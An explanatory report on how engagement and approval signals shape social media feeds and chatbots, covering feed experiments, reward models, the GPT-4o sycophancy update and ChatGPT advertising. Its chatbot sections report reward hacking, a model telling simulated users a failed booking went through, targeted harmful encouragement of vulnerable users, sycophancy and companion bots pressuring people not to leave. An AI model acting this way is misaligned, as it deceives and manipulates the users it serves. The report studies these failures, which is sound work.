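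Dai and Koh study ads that can raise the amount particular people are willing to pay. A single seller's customers again value the product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, and persuading someone costs more the more the ad has to raise that amount. Without ads, the seller charges $50. If it has to advertise equally to everyone, it charges about $57. With targeted ads, it charges about $82, because it can concentrate on persuading people who wouldn't quite have paid that much. Keen customers pay more for the same product, and the people the ads persuade pay more than it was worth to them before they saw the ads.

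Ads chosen to benefit consumers could bring the price down to about $27. They would persuade some people who value the product at slightly less than $27 to buy it, making a low price more profitable for the seller. Those buyers would lose a little, but the others would gain much more from the lower price. The same ability to target people can therefore move the price a long way in either direction, just as sorting buyers into groups can double their surplus or remove it.

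These prices hold only if ads can move a particular person's value to an exact figure. The studies of behavioural advertising that Kapczynski reviewed suggest that real ads are much weaker than that, so $82 is better read as a limit than as a forecast. Dai and Koh argue that AI is making persuasion more precise, and cite experiments in which language models were more persuasive than humans.

In their model, a ban on targeting or a tax on ads can reduce the harm to consumers but can't leave them better off than they would be with no ads. A regulator could do that only by limiting both how finely sellers target people and how far they persuade them. Acemoglu and colleagues think such rules would be difficult in practice because a regulator would probably need much of the detailed user information that only the platform has.

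## Experiments on social media feeds: does ranking for engagement serve users?

In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, a feed can keep people on a platform longer while making them worse off. Researchers have tested whether real feeds do this by comparing engagement-based feeds with alternatives and measuring outcomes other than time spent.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

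For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out ads, shuffled the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

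The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets' ratings. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of the other side (0.17 SD), though they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD).

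Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but participants preferred the tweets it chose by only 0.06 SD overall. By the same bell-curve calculation, participants would prefer the algorithm's tweet about 52% of the time. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones.

Survey answers aren't a perfect measure of what is good for people either. Someone may say they don't want angry tweets because that sounds like the right answer, or may enjoy one political argument a day but not ten. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

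A third feed, built for each person from the ten tweets they had rated most highly, contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed based on stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant but more one-sided. A variant that favoured the less hostile of equally rated tweets largely avoided this problem. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

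One explanation for the gap is that the training data consists largely of quick reactions. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, the computer scientist Kristina Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional responses are more frequent than considered ones and more consistent from person to person, so a model trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. Lerman did not run an experiment to test this argument.

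Amanda Agan and co-authors had looked for this effect on Facebook in *Automating Automaticity* (2023). They reasoned that people are most biased when they act automatically, so an algorithm trained on automatic behaviour should reproduce their biases. According to Milli and colleagues, Agan's team found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. On Twitter, the stated-preference feed had the opposite effect for political groups. People may favour their own race or religion without meaning to, but many seem to avoid their political opponents on purpose, so asking people what they want would correct only the first kind of bias.

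### Switching the algorithm off and on

Milli's team compared two sets of tweets at one moment, but other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months. These users spent less time on both platforms, but The Star (2023) reported that their political attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not change.

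The fall in use doesn't show whether the ranked feed served people well, and the researchers were mainly interested in politics. A chronological feed is also a weak basis for comparison. People follow pages and join groups on the assumption that Facebook will sort the posts, and an article in Tech Policy Press points out that without sorting they saw more untrustworthy content and liked what they saw less. Engagement ranking can be better for users than a chronological feed and still be worse than some other way of sorting.

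The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argues that the political results don't prove that feeds have no effect. In each of three experiments on Facebook's feed, including the chronological one, the effect on affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party) was smaller than 0.03 SD. But the researchers measured it after only about six weeks, and they changed individual users' feeds while those users' friends and family kept the old one. Facebook had also already cut back on partisan content. Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's effect on the whole country could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, which is large compared with the 1.1 SD rise in American polarisation over 40 years. He still doubts that social media caused most of that rise, partly because polarisation had been growing for two decades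 before social media existed.

A later experiment suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off may change little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching in both directions.

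Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, became more conservative by 0.12 SD. Among people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, engagement fell by an amount that could be due to chance, and political views did not shift detectably. Neither switch affected polarisation.

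The difference probably comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. The chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. Past rankings therefore shape chronological feeds too, so these feeds are not a clean baseline for the Meta experiments or Milli's audit.

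Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed may react to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Only 24% of participants had been using that feed, which they had to select themselves. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but couldn't rule out differences in personality. The political effect seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents. The experiment doesn't show that X's owner intended this effect, since earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

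Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, a result that attracted less attention but is the most relevant to whether ranking serves users. People who switched to the algorithm used X more but did not become measurably more or less satisfied with their lives. Life satisfaction is a coarse measure for this purpose, because a feed is a small part of most people's lives and a modest gain or loss could easily go undetected.

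Meta's involvement is a further reason for caution about the 2020 results. The company backed the research and could change its systems while the experiment was running. X could also change its systems during the experiment by Gauthier's team, but the team did not need X's cooperation. Working independently meant using a smaller sample and, for most participants, relying on their own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

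A third approach is to build the feeds from scratch. In an experiment published in Nature in May 2026, researchers gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, an open social network, one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological and one was deliberately diverse. The diverse feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, which is some evidence that people also like other kinds of ranking. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a 2024 paper on X, attempts to reduce polarisation by changing feeds have had mixed results, and some have increased it.

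### Using an app more than intended

These experiments vary the ranking and measure how use changes. Economists have also studied whether use reflects what people want, whatever the ranking. Someone who spends exactly as long on an app as they intend has no reason to restrict their own use tomorrow. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) based an experiment on this idea with about 2,000 American adults.

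Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they temporarily cut their social media use. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day and continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Other participants could set limits on their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially even though nobody paid them to set limits. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on it.

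The estimate assumes that people's advance plans reflect what they really want. That is reasonable, but people also make overambitious plans, and some may be glad they broke a limit for a good conversation. Even if the estimate is right, most of the time people spend on social media is intended. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remainder is due to ranking, since a chronological feed can be habit-forming too.

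The experiment casts doubt on the assumption in Kleinberg's model that people correctly predict what they will get out of a visit. Participants paid too little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also use a platform deliberately and still wish it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they later drew an amount at random and offered it only to students who had asked for that much or less. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a payment they would have accepted.

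The researchers then repeated the question for a case in which other students at the university were also asked to leave. Finally, they asked about a case in which all participating students at the university, including the respondent, would leave together.

| Average value placed on four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
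| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users' answers included | $43 | $9 |

A conventional estimate of consumer surplus would use only the first row, which puts a student's gain from a month of TikTok at $55. The same economists' original paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), explains that this measure takes everyone else's use as given, so it counts the cost of being the only one left out as a benefit of the app. Among users who wished they and their network could leave, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and 76% of this group on Instagram gave it as their main reason. Non-users were often worse off still, and 83% of those not on TikTok were willing to pay something to have it switched off on campus. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app with no social side, and only 5% of students wanted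 to live in a world without it.

The share of users who feel trapped depends on how the question is asked. In the payment question, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when researchers asked them directly. For Instagram, the share was higher with the direct question (57%) than with the payment question (46%). These differences may arise partly because a month's break shared with everyone on campus differs from abolishing an app for good. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that college students don't represent all users. Older people who joined Facebook to see photos of their grandchildren might well answer differently.

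The gap between the first and third rows also shows the risk of treating one person while the rest of the network stays the same. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a separate experiment on a proposed American TikTok ban, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everybody left TikTok at once than if they left alone. An experiment that changes one user's feed could likewise miss much of what would happen if a platform changed everyone's.

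### Hiding toxic posts

If toxic posts keep people on a platform, a company that profits from their attention has a reason to leave those posts up. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether toxic posts have this effect on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid any text that a model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. Over six weeks, without telling these users, it hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would otherwise have seen.

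An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9%, and saw 2.3 fewer ads a day, a drop of 27%. On Twitter, they saw 6% fewer ads. At the American ad price the researchers used, $6.72 per thousand showings, the lost Facebook ads would have brought in about 65 cents per person over the six weeks. That is very little per user, but it would matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, unless advertisers paid more to appear beside politer posts. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed may therefore lose some of its audience to competitors that don't.

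The lost minutes are weak evidence of whether people were better or worse off. To measure that, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied the toxicity of the posts shown to 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, suggesting that they would rather have avoided the posts that drew their clicks. But people found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version and didn't ask for more money to read it. The logs would record a click on the comments the same way in both cases.

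Users seem to dislike the toxic posts that earn platforms money, but hiding those posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression in a later experiment. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, again hiding toxic posts for six weeks, and gave them standard questionnaires on both conditions. Symptoms got worse by 0.15 SD in the group with the cleaner feeds, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points.

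Another group had a similar number of posts hidden at random, and their symptoms did not worsen, so the effect doesn't seem to come simply from having less to read. The researchers think loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD, explains the effect. Many toxic posts come from people users know or from their own political side, and hiding those posts also hides what their friends are arguing about. In line with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics.

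The effect is surprisingly large. The paper compares the size of the 12-point rise to the benefit of a successful psychotherapy programme in India, though here the change was for the worse. Hiding some rude posts in a desktop browser seems unlikely to do that much, and the sample is modest, so the finding needs replication before anyone redesigns a feed around it. It also covers only readers, not the people whom toxic posts attack. Still, it seriously challenges the assumption that content people object to must be bad for them. Leaving the platform altogether seems to have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people who quit Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 SD. If both results are right, social media does some harm on balance, but hostile posts are not the reason.

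### How far engagement and users' interests diverge, and for whom

By users' own account, ranking by engagement slightly improved most of what they saw on Twitter. Politics was the clearest exception. Someone who opens the app for football scores probably loses little, while someone who follows many political accounts gets angrier tweets than they want. This gap between what users see and what they want is real, but it is much smaller than the gap between a student's individual demand for TikTok and the same student's wish that everyone would leave it.

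The larger gaps have less to do with how a model ranks posts. If a platform stopped training on clicks, its users would still have trouble putting their phones down, and students would still join because their friends had. Better training objectives might reduce the time people regret spending there, especially objectives that give less weight to impulsive reactions, but none of these experiments measured by how much. They also didn't measure what people would pay for a differently ranked feed, which would be the most direct way to value the harm or benefit of engagement ranking to users.

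Engagement measures serve the interests of non-users worst. A student who stays off TikTok and feels excluded produces no clicks, watch time or replies there, so the loss doesn't affect a model trained on those signals or a launch metric based on them. If the student gives in and joins, their activity counts as a success in both.

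## Chatbots trained on user feedback: experiments and a documented failure

Chatbot users often explain what was wrong with an answer, while a click in a feed rarely shows why someone made it. Companies can therefore train on both the stated preferences and the behaviour recorded in chat logs.

### How a conversation becomes training data

A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and use reinforcement learning to make highly scored answers more likely. They can use conversations with users at either stage.

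Most people's chats can be used for training unless they object. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Going into 2026, ChatGPT users could opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic had left consumers' chats out of training unless they agreed, but in August 2025 it asked users of its chatbot, Claude, to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. Google tied training to the setting that saves a user's Gemini history, and that setting is on by default for adults. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if the user has turned training off.

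Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give a company explicit ratings. It can also use implicit feedback, such as whether someone regenerates an answer, how long the session lasts and whether they come back the next day. These signals can be ambiguous. *WildReward* (2026), which builds training labels from real chats, counts a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, don't count follow-up questions as feedback.

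There is a good case for using this data. Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share its users' priorities, while users bring real tasks and notice when an answer fails. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations message by message and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. In a larger sample, which they labelled automatically, refusals did not explain most of the complaints. They made up fewer than 3% of the model's responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Complaints can also be specific, as when a user asks the chatbot to label the vertical axis of a chart and so tells the developer what was missing.

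Turning complaints into better models is harder. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. On one set of chats, an automated judge that was shown the complaint rated the rewrite based on it higher in only 48% of cases. Training on the content of the complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

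Praise can also be misleading, because some users praise a model for going along with a request it should have refused. *WildReward* points out that users also often react badly to correct refusals.

### Fitting a model to users' hearts

Most answers never get a rating, so a company has to estimate what users would have thought of them. It does this with a reward model, which takes a conversation and a possible answer and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one from the heart emoji that people can add to a Meta AI message.

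Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10% so that a reward model had enough to learn from, and trained it with log loss to predict which messages would get one. They then used it to train a chat model. For each prompt, this model wrote four answers, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety.

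The team tested three versions on live users that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The helpfulness figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

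The last column shows reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't said they were leaving. A company trying to lengthen sessions would be unlikely to want this, so training a chatbot for approval and training it for time spent can encourage opposite behaviour.

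Meta still had a business reason to care about hearts. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot would probably both give hearts and come back.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, had already used chat behaviour more directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given answer. The chatbot wrote four possible answers, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning.

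This made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers also ran a thirty-day test of three reward models, each trained to predict a different outcome. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
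| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue the conversation lengthened chats the most but brought back the fewest people. A request for another answer is a fairly clear sign that the user disliked the first one, and avoiding answers that prompted these requests seems to have mattered more for retention than lengthening each chat. Session length was therefore a poor objective even for Chai's own purposes. The researchers didn't examine whether the people who stayed were better off.

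Meta pursued engagement on a larger scale with the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters in *CharacterFlywheel* and say their goal was to improve engagement. The team found signals from users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, so it relied mostly on paid annotators, who compared pairs of answers and picked the more engaging one.

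A reward model can learn from pairs of answers in which an annotator preferred one, using a penalty of −ln σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a 73% probability, and the penalty is 0.31. Meta used predictions of users' behaviour, such as whether they would reply within ten minutes, only to help select examples for fine-tuning. Its annotators would have rewarded engaging answers even without those predictions.

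In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did with them. With the exception, version 12, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its answers to real users' prompts above the previous version's 71% of the time, a higher win rate than for any successful release. The chat model had learned to write answers that scored well with the reward model instead of answers that engaged users. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

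### Simulated users who could be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn if some users approved of answers that harmed them. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Meta model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

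In one setting, simulated users described a temptation such as drug use to a therapy chatbot. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to give it. In another, a chatbot tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. Since users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and conversations, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

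Training on user feedback rewards a chatbot for treating users differently. If 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and the rest only to good advice, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly gets all 1,000. Personalisation can therefore serve most users well and harm a few without lowering the average rating.

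Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Even without the safety data, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

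The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some settings, but in the therapy setting the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

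These results show what training on approval can do, but not how often it happens. The researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and what they would reward, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their simulation produced ratings on demand, whereas Meta's users left a heart on one message in a thousand, so a real model would have far fewer examples from any small group. The argument about targeting is harder to dismiss, because users reveal a great deal about themselves as they chat, while a paid annotator is usually anonymous to the model.

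### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

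OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

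The company's tests missed the problem. The results of its standard evaluations of skills and personality looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model thought it felt "slightly off", but they worried mostly about its tone and style.

OpenAI also tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the launch metrics overlapped with the new training signal, as they had at YouTube with watch time. Given these results, OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts.

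By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account that followed, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when user trials looked good. It didn't say it would stop training on ratings. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported sycophancy tests, which suggests it kept at least some of its promises.

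This case rests on OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, which the company called an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. But a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in its own training, and the episode matches researchers' earlier warnings.

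### Flattery and dependence

Other chatbots also flatter users, though GPT-4o did so to an unusual degree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

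The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those given the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher on the rating scale. The chatbot that gave the more one-sided advice would therefore have scored higher on user approval.

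However, the experiment had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. The experiment also measured intentions after a single conversation, which is weak evidence of lasting dependence. Training on ratings may not be the main cause of the flattery. Williams and colleagues note that researchers hadn't established how much of it comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text models are first trained on.

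Evidence about longer use is mixed. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people, heavier users of ChatGPT reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But the participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may chat more. Other experiments have found that AI companions can relieve loneliness.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI friends, partners and fictional characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, held short conversations on six of them, said goodbye 200 times on each, and recorded how often the reply pressed the user to stay. Replies that did so included appeals to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), teasers about something the user would miss, and role-play in which the character grabbed the user's arm.

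| App | Showed ads | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The researchers also tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. With the other tactics, people stayed 42 to 63 seconds.

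The teaser kept people chatting by making them curious, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under all the tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. In another experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, so a company that judged the tactics by session length could be wrong about what was good for itself as well as for its users.

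De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies design these replies to keep users, since the apps earn more from people who stay. The audit can't confirm this because it recorded the apps' replies, not how companies trained them. Chai, which had published a method for rewarding longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Some of the replies may imitate fiction. Chai's researchers had trained their 2023 chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull, and novels often include characters who beg a lover not to leave.

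### Approval without advertisers

Training a chatbot for user approval can make it flatter people or try to keep them from leaving, even without advertising. The simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues paid nothing and saw no ads. OpenAI wasn't yet selling ads in ChatGPT when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it attributes the problem to the choice and weighting of reward signals. Among the companion apps, the three that showed ads had the two highest rates of clinging replies and one of the lowest, so the rates don't clearly follow business model either.

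Money still matters, but less directly. Subscribers who like a chatbot are more likely to renew, and Meta's heart reactions correlated with return visits. Flourish, the only one of the six audited apps with no manipulative replies, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit, though it was also the only one built mainly for mental health.

A chatbot company that charges a fixed subscription profits more from renewals than from longer chats, because it pays for the computing power behind every answer. A subscriber who chats all evening costs more to serve than one who gets a good answer and leaves. Selling advertising space inside the conversation would give the company a new reason to want longer chats.

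## Advertising in chatbots: company documents, audits and experiments

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first only in the United States and only for logged-in adults using the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). People on more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to users it believes to be under 18, or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

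### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

ChatGPT uses one system to write answers and another to find ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises an account of the ad system that OpenAI published in October. If someone asks which boots to take on a wet walking holiday, the ad system looks for matching ads by turning the conversation into search queries, perhaps "waterproof walking boots", and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. The system then checks the candidates for relevance and likely engagement, applies each advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates. An auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad appears below the answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

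If the user has left personalisation on, the system also considers past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. Someone who complained last month about their wide feet might see a different boot. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. They can't see the queries that the system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to their ads, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' privacy but prevents advertisers from checking how the system interpreted a conversation.

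OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted second-price auction much like Google's. OpenAI says the system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. When their interests conflict, the outcome depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to relevance, and the help page doesn't give a formula.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for views or clicks, or ask the system to aim for conversions such as purchases. In one kind of conversion campaign, they still pay for each click, but the system looks for people who are likely to buy. OpenAI therefore needs to know who bought something, and shops send it their sales records, much as they do for Meta. What people do after a conversation thus becomes behavioural data for choosing later ads. OpenAI explains in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that such signals help it build systems "accountable to real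 outcomes rather than impressions alone". By the end of August, most campaigns aimed for clicks or conversions.

### How fast the business has grown

On 1 April 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its recent rate, was $100 million. By 31 August the figure was $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the ads had reached 89 countries.

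A billion dollars a year is still less than a dollar for each of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI's ad revenue goals were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). To meet the 2026 goal, OpenAI would have to earn at least $1.9 billion in the last four months of the year, nearly six times its August rate. With the same number of users, the 2030 goal works out at about $83 a year for each. OpenAI could get closer to that goal by attracting more users, but it also has a strong reason to show more ads or better-targeted ones.

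Longer chats would create more space for ads, but OpenAI doesn't seem to need more space yet. In November it signed deals with two advertising software companies to fill space it hadn't sold, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. For now, OpenAI probably gains more from finding advertisers and predicting which users will buy than from making chats longer. That could change if demand from advertisers catches up with the available space.

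### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's central pledge is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says that each ad is labelled and kept apart from the answer, and that advertisers don't receive people's conversations. It also says that the ad system has its own models, services and code, so a fault in it doesn't delay a reply. The ad system does, however, receive information about the conversation.

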